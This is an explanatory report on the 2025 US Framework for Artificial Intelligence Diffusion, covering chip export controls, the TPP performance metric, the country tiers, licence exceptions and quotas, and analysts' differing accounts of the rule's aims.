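# The 2025 US AI diffusion rule and where frontier models are trained

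## How do US export controls on AI chips work, and what did they cover before 2025?

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, was a US export regulation that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, in the final week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most capable closed AI models, to any country. It was meant to keep the largest chip clusters, which can train the most capable models, in the United States and a short list of allies, and it capped the number of chips that most other countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule in November 2026.

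The 2025 AI diffusion rule extended chip export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 and later expanded.

### Why chips and weights

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached at the time. Its developers start with a design, a long series of mathematical operations written as computer code, which produces close to nonsense before training. During training, a cluster of computers feeds the program huge amounts of data while an optimisation algorithm scores the output and adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve the results. Anyone who has the finished weights and the code can run the model without training anything. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the diffusion rule, describes the weights as valuable property because competitors can often find a model's design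 in public documents, or reverse-engineer it, with much less work than a new training run may take.

A rough calculation shows why training needs so many chips. The largest training runs when BIS wrote the rule used about 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard chip for this work at the time, performs just under 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. One H100 would need about 8,000 years to finish such a run, while 100,000 working as a single machine would need a month. The chips have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run, so developers put them in large data centers with fast links. BIS noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models severalfold each year and planned to build clusters many times larger by 2030.

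Chips and model weights are easier to control than ideas and data, which also go into a model but cross borders easily and leave little trace. Chips are physical objects that a developer must order by the thousand, and the weights are a file that a careful owner can lock up. So a government that wants to influence who has frontier models can restrict the chips used to train them or the weights that training produces. BIS controlled both in the diffusion rule.

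Export controls on chips only work while buyers have no good substitute. BIS acknowledged this in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), where it answered public comments on the first chip controls. It said those controls targeted "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed and that China did not make, and it accepted that they might give Chinese suppliers a chance to fill the gap.

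### How an export licence works

US export controls on AI chips are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act authorises the president to regulate exports and directs him to do so mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled product a classification code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Exporters use the code, destination, buyer and intended use to determine whether a sale needs a licence.

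If an export needs a licence, the exporter applies and officials decide, usually starting from a stated presumption. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. They judge some applications case by case, with no presumption either way. Licence exceptions let exporters ship without an ordinary licence if they meet certain conditions. BIS created one in October 2023 for gaming chips and some weaker data-center chips. CSET, a technology-policy research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip. A seller could ship it to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam without a licence, but had to submit an expedited application to BIS at least 25 days before shipping it to China.

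The controls still apply to the chips after the first sale. A company in Dubai that resells its H100s to a buyer in another country is re-exporting them, and a sale to a new user within the UAE is an in-country transfer. Either can require a US licence, even when no American is party to the deal.

Most advanced AI chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. BIS regulates such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The rule applies very widely because nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment. Chinese designs are also covered. According to CSET, a Chinese firm that designs a controlled chip with American software needs a US licence to send the design file to TSMC.

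BIS usually makes these changes by interim final rule. An agency ordinarily proposes a rule, collects comments, answers them and then puts the rule into force. An interim final rule takes effect first, and the agency answers comments later, if it revises the rule at all. Companies objected to this process after October 2022, and some asked for longer notice. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile components for supercomputers. It answered the comments, 43 submissions on 78 topics, a year later. The diffusion rule was also an interim final rule, but BIS gave companies four months to comply, which put the deadline well after the change of president on 20 January 2025.

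### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a measure of computing power called total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and almost all the arithmetic in AI training takes this form. The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that handles 16-bit numbers does more work per operation than one limited to 8-bit numbers, so it scores higher at the same number of operations per second.

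Nvidia advertises about 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits for the H100. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The regulation counts only performance without sparsity, which is half as much, or about 989 trillion. This lower figure counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so MacTOPS is half of it, about 494.7, and the TPP is 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the H100 performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value applies.

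Dividing TPP by 15,800 converts it to H100-equivalents, so a cluster with 158 million TPP has the computing power of 10,000 H100s. The conversion is rough because TPP leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect how fast a cluster can train a model.

A data-center chip falls under 3A090.a, the strictest category, if it meets either of two tests:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
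- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuitry in square millimetres, counting only circuitry made with modern manufacturing processes. The H100 scores more than three times the threshold in the first test. The second test is meant for smaller chips. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and falls under 3A090.a. If the area were 400 square millimetres, the density would be 5 and the chip would fall under 3A090.b, a less strictly controlled category.

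CSET suggests that officials probably chose this complicated arrangement because they worried that Chinese companies would train large models on greater numbers of weaker chips, but a flat limit of 1,600 would also have caught discontinued data-center chips and consumer gaming cards. Density serves as a proxy for how modern a chip is. Manufacturers can't avoid the controls by mounting several small chips on one circuit board, because BIS adds up their performance.

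### The controls of 2022 to 2024

Before 2022, the United States mostly restricted exports to particular companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the first Trump administration relied mainly on adding Chinese firms such as Huawei to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations whose activities the US government considers contrary to its interests.

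In October 2022 BIS moved from listing individual companies to restricting a whole class of advanced chips for all of China. It justified the rule by citing the Chinese military's use of advanced computing to improve the speed and accuracy of its decisions (Federal Register, 2022). BIS later added the more practical reason that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology also serves the armed forces, had made it much harder to tell which sales would stay civilian. The controls also covered the equipment for making advanced chips, to keep China from building its own.

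Under the original rules, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia legally designed chips for the Chinese market that stayed under the speed limit, and BIS came to believe that these chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. In October 2023, BIS dropped the speed test and adopted the limits described above.

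The 2023 revision also applied to many more buyers. The 2022 controls had covered China and, soon afterwards, Macau. BIS now added 43 countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. It also began requiring licences based on where a buyer was headquartered. A company needed a licence wherever in the world it bought the chips if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. CSET noted that BIS had never before used headquarters in this way to stop circumvention.

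| Buyer | Likely outcome after October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Any company in China | Denial |
| Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba (Chinese) | Denial |
| Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud (French) | Approval |
| German subsidiary of Tencent (Chinese) | Case-by-case review |
| German company in Germany | No licence needed |

In October 2024 BIS opened its validated end-user programme to data centers. An operator in a country subject to the licence requirement could apply once for approval, accept security conditions, and then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The diffusion rule later used this programme much more heavily. On 2 December 2024 BIS issued two rules that added 140 companies to the Entity List, widened the foreign direct product rule and restricted high-bandwidth memory (Allen and Goldston 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*). This memory is made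 of stacked chips that sit next to the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy, so a Chinese company that made a good AI processor would still need it.

At the end of 2024, a data-center company in Brazil or Malaysia could buy any number of H100s without a US export license, unless a company from China or another arms-embargoed country was party to the deal. BIS also had no specific control on the weights of AI models. It tried to change both with the diffusion rule.

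### Rented chips

A developer can train on chips it does not own by renting a cluster from a cloud company and sending instructions over the internet. The controls had a gap for this kind of remote access, and the gap dated back to a letter of January 2009.

A company asked BIS whether the export regulations applied to selling computing capacity over a network. BIS (2009) answered that they did not cover the service itself, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. It also did not count as the exporter of data the customer produced on its machines, which matters for AI because that data might be the weights of a trained model. American providers still needed a licence if they knew that the service would directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with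 chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Treasury sanctions could apply separately.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) restated this view in answer to a narrower question. BIS concluded that no export of software took place when foreign customers used software on an American server without downloading it.

Both documents were replies to individual enquiries, and BIS warned in the first that different facts might lead to a different answer. The first enquiry, received in October 2008, was about grid and cloud computing, years before anyone trained a large language model. BIS's interpretation still held when AI chips came under control, and the law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that until November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access to users in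 places where shipping the chips would have required a licence.

After October 2023, a Tencent subsidiary in Germany needed a US licence to buy H100s but could rent the same chips from a German or American cloud company. CSET pointed this out at the time and expected BIS to deal with it within a year or so, but BIS took three years. In the meantime, Chinese companies could still use advanced chips remotely, as McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*.

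### The diffusion rule from issue to removal

- **13 January 2025.** BIS issued the rule, which took effect the same day. The Federal Register printed it on 15 January. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* told companies that they could use some of the new licence exceptions and authorisations at once.
- **13 May 2025.** The Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.
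- **15 May 2025.** This was the date by which companies would have had to comply with most of the rule, and also the last day for public comments. The text remained law, and GAO confirmed a year later that it was still legally in effect.
- **19 November 2026.** A new interim final rule removed most of the diffusion rule and for the first time restricted remote access to advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary.

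## What was the rule meant to achieve?

In the preamble, the explanatory text before the legal provisions, BIS justified the rule mostly by citing the danger of theft. White House officials who presented the rule to reporters spoke more about where companies would build their data centers, and outside analysts suggested further motives.

### The argument in the preamble

BIS began with the dangers of capable models in the wrong hands. It cited US intelligence assessments that AI might help armed forces, support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to develop chemical or biological weapons. It then described three conflicting effects that the spread of such models would have on the United States.

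Every export of an advanced model, or of the chips to make one, gives thieves another target. BIS wrote that some risk remains even when the buyer has passed government checks and the country is an ally with strong export controls, and that the risk may be greatest for the newest and largest models. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries where the sale needed no licence. Model weights are even harder to protect than chips because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

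But BIS also wanted trusted organisations abroad to have the technology. It argued that the world could not get the full benefit of AI unless these organisations obtained large numbers of chips, or models, partly because they might find uses that American companies would miss. It also held that US security depends on American leadership in the industry, and that to keep that lead, American developers might need to build large clusters and store models abroad, near their foreign customers.

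A general ban on exports would have reduced the risk of theft but sacrificed the other two interests. BIS instead decided to control where the chips and weights were. A model can be trained in a safe country and its weights kept in secure storage while people elsewhere use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to a model on another company's computers. BIS placed no new restrictions on either kind of access. A hospital in Nairobi could use an American model as soon as its developer offered it there, while the weights stayed in Virginia.

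BIS called the rule a logical extension of its earlier controls. The agency had treated even a few advanced chips as dangerous if they went to China. It now concluded that exports to most other countries were dangerous in quantities large enough to train the most advanced models.

BIS was open in the preamble about trying to influence where training happens. It wanted the large clusters "built in destinations that pose comparatively low risks of diversion or misuse". It wrote that buyers in second-tier countries would be able to develop any model "short of the frontier". It set the limits for approved data-center companies from those countries by estimating how large a cluster the most advanced models would require in each period up to 2027, then allowing a cluster about 12 months behind. Describing the rule's scope on a call with reporters, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said, "The focus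 is on the frontier," according to Good Morning America.

BIS applied two tests to decide which countries were low-risk. A country's government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and its companies had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. The second test is political, so a country with excellent customs enforcement could still fail it.

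BIS also argued that spreading the best weights and largest clusters in stages would improve safety by allowing time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop mitigations before the next stage. The rule offered only weak support for this. The delay would have been about a year, and BIS did not require American developers to use it for testing or anything else. The delay also applied only to chips and weights. Anyone abroad could use a new model through an API from the day of its release, so dangers from ordinary use would have spread without delay. Developers remained free to publish their weights.

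### Places, nationalities and numbers

A government that wants to limit frontier AI could restrict where companies train models, which countries' companies can train them, or how many companies can do so. These are easy to confuse because a policy aimed at one usually affects the others. For example, an American company could train its next model in Abu Dhabi, which would change the location of training but not the company's nationality.

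The diffusion rule most directly restricted where companies could install computing power. An American company operating in Abu Dhabi would have faced a limit on how much of its computing power it could install there, even if the Bureau of Industry and Security had no objection to the company itself.

BIS also restricted companies by nationality, but less completely. The licence exception for first-tier countries covered only companies headquartered in one of them, so the German subsidiary of an Emirati company could not use it. A German company that used it had to certify that it would not, without BIS's permission, rent a company from outside the first tier enough computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold for controlled weights. Second-tier companies could still train smaller models in Germany, or at home.

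The rule affected the number of developers only indirectly. Ordinary buyers in a second-tier country shared one allocation, so a large purchase by one company left less for the rest. BIS set no limit on how many companies in the United States or other first-tier countries could train frontier models, or on how large those models could be. The rule was not designed to slow frontier development as a whole, and BIS, which listed American leadership among its aims, did not present it that way.

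### Computing power as leverage

Lennart Heim of the US research organisation RAND explained the rule in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), published the day after BIS issued the rule. He described computing power as a "strategic leverage point" through which the United States could shape the spread of AI. He saw the rule as an attempt to keep the United States and its partners ahead, manage security risks and spread useful technology at the same time.

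In Frazier, Heim and colleagues' *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a podcast recorded that week, Heim described in more detail how the leverage works. A government can stop chips at a border, but not data or algorithms. American companies also designed all the leading AI chips, and the allies that help make them were all in the first tier. The United States could therefore attach conditions to a sale and expect most buyers to accept them.

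The rule was designed to preserve US influence after chips were delivered, when a seller usually loses it. In the ChinaTalk podcast *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Heim explained that approved data-center operators would have to account for their chips twice a year and could face inspections by BIS. They would also have to monitor their customers' activity because export controls left a gap for remote access. Heim wanted governments to focus less on the chips, which people can smuggle, and more on who is using the computing power.

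This account also suggests another reason to leave APIs and most cloud services open. Heim compared them to the international banking system, where customers have access whenever they want it but someone else can cut them off. He called this "weaponized interdependence", a term for using other countries' reliance on a shared network to put pressure on them. A second-tier country that rents computing power from Microsoft gets most of the practical benefit of owning chips, but Microsoft, and through it the US government, can withdraw the service. Heim said on the Lawfare podcast that the question behind the rule was who holds "ultimate authority over these chips".

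Heim's account fits the rule's text well, including parts that look odd if the only aim was to stop theft, such as the generous treatment of American cloud companies. But the leverage depends on buyers having no good substitute, and he recommended checking every six months or every year whether that was still true.

### Four accounts of the purpose

The most common explanation is that the United States wanted to keep AI technology from China. Greg Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said on the center's podcast *AI Diffusion Framework*, on the day of the announcement, that the administration believed transformative AI was close and that "it matters a lot that we get there before China". Sara McNaughton, who worked on the BIS team that wrote the rule, later argued in *AI National Security Policy* that if the United States lost the AI race to China, it would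 lose its military advantage for decades.

Evidence suggested a gap in the existing controls. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was already a leading customer of several American cloud companies. He added that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data-center capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies, and that this was roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, said in the same discussion that BIS could hardly look for diverted chips when it did not know where the data centers were. A worldwide licence requirement would have given BIS that information.

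Diversion to China appears in almost every step of the preamble, so preventing it was clearly one aim, but that aim does not explain the whole rule. BIS left the restrictions on China unchanged and let most buyers elsewhere order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, even though smugglers can also use small orders. Preventing smuggling also does not require limits that grow with the size of the next frontier cluster.

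Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) that the administration had barred American companies from selling a small number of chips to China, and had not tried to deprive any country of commercial technology. He called this a "small yard, high fence". That fairly describes the 2022 controls, but the diffusion rule required a licence to export the same chips to any country. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who was broadly sympathetic to the rule, called it "a big step change" from that approach.

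Other analysts emphasised the rule's role in bargaining. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) traces the rule to a negotiation with G42, an Emirati technology company that needed US licences for Nvidia chips after October 2023. G42 got the licences after months of talks, in which it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. US officials liked the result but could not repeat the process for every company and country, so they wrote standard terms. Just Security's *The Future of the AI Diffusion Framework* calls this use of exports as leverage the rule's "real innovation".

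The text supports this account too. A second-tier country could double its chip allocation if its government gave the United States suitable assurances. The White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists export controls, technology security and even clean energy among the subjects of such agreements. Under the published terms, a country could earn more chips and a company could earn many more by meeting security standards, but even that company would stay a generation behind the frontier. BIS also gave countries no procedure for joining the first tier. Heim, who otherwise defended the rule, thought this too rigid and wanted clear conditions for promotion. If better security abroad had been the main goal, BIS would have had good reason to offer promotion as a reward.

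Some observers suspected that the United States was protecting its own companies. Just Security suggests that the terms for cloud companies may have been meant "to entrench the long-term dominance of American hyperscalers", the few companies that run the largest cloud services. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, thought the rule could eliminate many of the hyperscalers' competitors, because a country such as Brunei would have to rent computing power from Amazon instead of building a national cluster with Nvidia's help. The Carnegie Endowment warns only that other countries might see the rule as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

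Under the rule, a company from a first-tier country could get one approval to build data centers in most of the world, while one from a second-tier country had to apply country by country. Officials also said openly that they wanted other countries to depend on American technology. The White House wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails", and Sullivan told Bloomberg News in *Biden Aide* that the rule's two core objectives were to maintain American leadership in frontier AI and to have US rather than Chinese technology power AI development around the world.

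Still, the government's trust in large cloud companies as operators explains their advantage better than a concern for American companies' profits does. Heim made the same point, saying he trusted Microsoft more than a local company to run a data center in the UAE. The rule worked against American profits by restricting Nvidia's sales across most of the world. Patel expected Nvidia to lose business because the West did not have enough data-center space for all the chips it could no longer sell elsewhere. The rule also limited where American cloud companies could build, and it let French or Japanese competitors apply for the same worldwide approval.

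The remaining aim was "keeping frontier training at home", as the White House fact sheet put it. Officials stated this aim more plainly than any of the critics did. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Sullivan said that the rule would ensure that the infrastructure for frontier training stayed in the United States and closely allied countries. He also gave reporters an economic reason, according to Swanson's *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I.'s Global Spread* (2025) in the New York Times. He did not want this capacity to be "offshored like chips and batteries", industries that the United States had since spent hundreds of billions of dollars to bring back.

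The concern was mostly about the Gulf states, which had cheap energy and plenty of money for data centers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that cloud companies follow such incentives and have no commercial reason to ask whether the host country shares American interests. Goodrich compared the situation to chipmaking, where foreign subsidies had helped reduce the US share of world production from nearly 40 percent in 1990 to less than 20 percent. Most of the world's AI computing power was still in the United States in January 2025, so the government was trying to preserve an existing advantage. Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, defended the policy that April by saying that since the United States and its allies were so far ahead in computing power, "we should be careful where we send this" (The National, 2025).

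This reading fits the provisions best. American cloud companies that wanted worldwide approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and three quarters in first-tier countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country. For the largest companies, 7 percent might still have been hundreds of thousands of chips, so Sullivan's word "ensure" was too strong. He also argued on economic grounds that American leadership was a reason to keep large clusters in the United States, whereas BIS, in the preamble, treated it as a reason to let companies build some of them abroad and justified the limits on location by the risk of theft and misuse.

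## Which countries and companies could buy how many chips?

BIS softened the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement with exceptions and quotas that depended on where the chips were going, where the buyer's parent company was headquartered and how much computing power the buyer wanted.

To make the licence requirement worldwide, BIS had to widen the foreign direct product rule, which had covered AI chips only if they were bound for certain groups of countries. BIS replaced the list of groups with the word "worldwide", so an H100 sent from Taiwan to Brazil needed US permission. The change applied only to the strictest category of chip, 3A090.a, and to computers containing such chips, and it left the licence requirements for the weaker 3A090.b chips as they were. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), Nvidia's H20, a scaled-down chip designed for the Chinese market,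 fell below the control thresholds and did not count toward any country's quota.

### Three groups of countries

The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Ireland, Spain and Italy. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

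BIS chose the favored countries using two tests of low risk: whether a country had safeguards against chip diversion, and whether its companies were likely to use AI in line with US and allied interests. BIS did not publish an assessment of each country alongside the rule, so an excluded government could not tell from the text which test it had failed.

Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were on the first-tier list. Austria, Greece, Poland and Portugal were among those left out. The list did not follow NATO membership either, since it included Ireland, which is not a member, and left out Poland and Portugal, which are. Companies can normally move equipment freely within the EU's single market, but under the diffusion rule a German company would have needed US authorisation to move H100s from Berlin to its own data center in Warsaw, because the move would have been a re-export to a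 second-tier country.

The third tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the export regulations). BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for them. All other countries were in the second tier, which Rhodium Group described as running "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia". *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis by the New Delhi defence research institute MP-IDSA, notes that this tier included India.

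The numbered tiers came from law firms and think tanks. BIS did not use the word "tier" in the preamble or the licensing provisions. It referred instead to destinations listed in "paragraph (a) of supplement no. 5 to part 740", to Country Group D:5 and Macau, and to "all other destinations". The numbered tiers are much easier to use, but they can suggest that countries could move from one tier to the next. The closest a country could come to moving up was a listing in paragraph (b) of the same supplement, for governments that had given the United States assurances about protecting chips. A listing could double a country's allocation, but it did not give the country's companies the first-tier exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) still listed no countries under paragraph (b) in late February 2025.

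### How a company's headquarters mattered

A company had first-tier status only if both it and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its corporate group, had their headquarters in first-tier countries. Without the parent requirement, a company from any country could have opened a subsidiary in Ireland and bought as many chips as it liked.

Before the diffusion rule, BIS already applied a headquarters test to companies from third-tier countries. For the most advanced chips, the rule moved that test to another part of the regulations, according to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, a summary of BIS guidance by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule also added a milder test for companies from second-tier countries.

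A buyer's access depended on both where the chips would go and where its parent company was headquartered. The Frankfurt subsidiary of a Swiss bank could not use the first-tier exception, because Switzerland was not in the first tier. A French company's data center in Zurich could not use it either, because Zurich was outside the first tier, but the company was eligible for the worldwide approval that Swiss companies could not get. A Chinese company's subsidiary in either city faced a presumption of denial.

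BIS's November 2026 rule again treated buyers differently depending on where they were headquartered. It introduced a licence requirement for five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempted qualifying buyers headquartered in the US, according to Morrison Foerster.

### The main routes to chips

A buyer outside the third tier had five main ways to get advanced AI chips. BIS evidently counted one H100 as 15,825 TPP, since its quotas for approved data-center operators are exact multiples of that number. The conversions here use the same figure.

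| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-tier exception | First-tier companies, for chips in first-tier countries | None | One-time certificate restricting resale and rental |
| Small-order exception | Any company outside the third tier | 26.9 million TPP (1,700 H100s) per buyer per year | Certificate; notice to BIS |
| Ordinary licence in a second-tier country | Buyers without another authorisation | 790 million TPP (50,000 H100s) per country for 2025 to 2027; up to twice that with government assurances | Purchase order; licence usually valid for one year |
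| National validated end user | Any company outside the third tier, for one country at a time | 633 million TPP (40,000 H100s) in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million (320,000) in 2027 | Security conditions, customer lists, reports |
| Universal validated end user | First-tier companies, for any country outside the third tier | 7 percent of the company's total in one second-tier country; 25 percent in all of them | Security conditions, reports |

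Only chips under an ordinary licence counted against the country allocation.

### Buying within the first tier

A first-tier company could buy any number of advanced AI chips for use in a first-tier country under BIS's Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception. It first had to sign a certificate promising not to use the chips in any way the export regulations prohibit, and not to transfer them to a company located or headquartered outside the first tier without BIS's permission. It also had to accept a limit on renting them to such companies for training.

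The seller had to collect the certificate once and tell the buyer in writing, with each shipment, which chips the exception covered. It had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving a cumulative total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. BIS would therefore have learned the names of large first-tier buyers, but the exception did not require them to report regularly on where they installed their chips.

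The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contained *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in August 2026. The exception also required an approved or authorised company to have designed certain chips, a condition that dated from the day after the diffusion rule's publication.

### Small orders, gaming chips and factories

The Low Processing Performance exception for small orders let any company outside the third tier receive chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence. BIS counted shipments from all sellers together and applied the limit to the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a corporate group could not raise its limit by ordering through several subsidiaries.

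The seller had to deal with the buyer without a distributor and obtain a certificate that the order would not take the buyer over its limit. It also had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of the shipment, and notify BIS before any shipment with 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. A first-tier company that owned chips for someone else to operate could count them against the operator's limit instead of its own. This would have let an American supplier place chips it owned at several foreign universities without using up its limit at the first one.

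The White House expected the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders to fall into this category, mostly from universities, hospitals and research organisations. The rule would have made buying chips easier for some of them, such as a university in Abu Dhabi, which had needed a licence for even one H100 since October 2023.

However, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left the small-order exception off the rule's list of the only exceptions that sellers could use for advanced chips in the countries covered by its 2023 controls. This was probably an oversight, since both the exception's text and the BIS press release exclude only the third tier.

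The most powerful gaming cards exceed the limits in 3A090.a, so BIS also had to keep the worldwide requirement from applying to gamers. It extended Advanced Computing Authorized, an existing exception for gaming chips and some weaker data-center chips, to every country outside the third tier. Sellers to third-tier buyers still had to notify BIS in advance under a separate exception, Notified Advanced Computing. BIS required several new details in that notice, including the chip's memory bandwidth, whether the buyer would install it in a cluster and, if so, the cluster's total computing power.

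Factories needed different treatment because they handle many chips they do not keep. A plant in Mexico could assemble servers containing 50,000 H100s for American customers without adding any computing power to Mexico. The Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception allowed private companies outside the third tier to receive any number of chips for development, production or storage, if the final customers were also outside the third tier. The companies could not train models on the chips, and no company controlled by a foreign government qualified. Sellers had to be able to account for the chips entering and leaving each factory, with records updated at least every six months.

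### The country allocation

A second-tier company without special approval needed an ordinary licence to buy more than 1,700 H100s in a year. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed for a given country reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and would then apply a policy of denial. The allocation was the same for every second-tier country, including India, with more than 1.4 billion people, and Iceland, with about 400,000.

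The 790 million TPP cap applied to the total computing power installed from 2025 to 2027. A country that reached it in 2025 could not expect more licences before 2028, except to replace chips. BIS stopped counting a chip if it broke, disappeared, moved elsewhere or went to a new owner. It did not count chips exported before 2025, which helped countries whose companies had bought early. BIS set no figure for after 2027 and planned to review the allocations annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

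Each application had to include a purchase order for the quantity requested, although the order could depend on BIS granting the licence. The licence would normally expire after one year, compared with four years for most other exports. These conditions made it harder for one company to reserve a large part of a country's allocation for chips it might never buy. BIS also set up a public web page showing how much of each country's allocation it had licensed.

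A government could get up to twice the allocation, or about 100,000 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with US security interests. BIS told companies that wanted more chips than the allocation allowed to say so in their applications and name the foreign officials whom the US government should contact to discuss such assurances.

Rhodium Group described the allocation as a cap on the advanced chips a country could import, but added that countries could get around the cap by working with approved cloud companies. BIS wanted them to do this, and wrote that the allocations would encourage companies to qualify as validated end users, whose chips did not count toward the allocation. The number of small orders in a country was also unlimited. In principle, 30 buyers each ordering the maximum could have brought 51,000 H100s into a country in a single year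 without using any of its allocation.

BIS did not make clear how the allocation applied to companies from first-tier countries building in second-tier countries. One paragraph of the licensing policy gives a presumption of approval, with no stated limit, to any buyer headquartered in a first-tier country. The next applies the allocation to exports "to or within" a second-tier country. A French company building in Malaysia, for example, falls under both paragraphs.

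The preamble describes the allocation as a limit on buyers with headquarters outside the first tier. Law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, likewise says that first-tier companies get a presumption of approval regardless of the allocation. But BIS said in its public guidance that any chips licensed to a company without validated status would count against the host country's allocation. Both can be true if BIS meant to approve the French company's application and leave fewer chips for Malaysian companies. BIS did not resolve the question before the government decided not to enforce the rule.

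### National validated end users

A company that wanted a large cluster in a second-tier country could apply to become a national validated end user. This status gave the company its own chip quota in one country, and it had to apply again to build in another. The company that owned the chips applied, and if another company operated them, that company needed the status too.

BIS published the quotas for three years in advance:

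| Period | Limit per company per country (million TPP) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
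| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Each figure is the total a company could have installed by then. A company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could have added 20,000 in the next quarter. The figure of 320,000 chips in the White House fact sheet is the limit for 2027, and a company approved at the start could have installed only an eighth of that.

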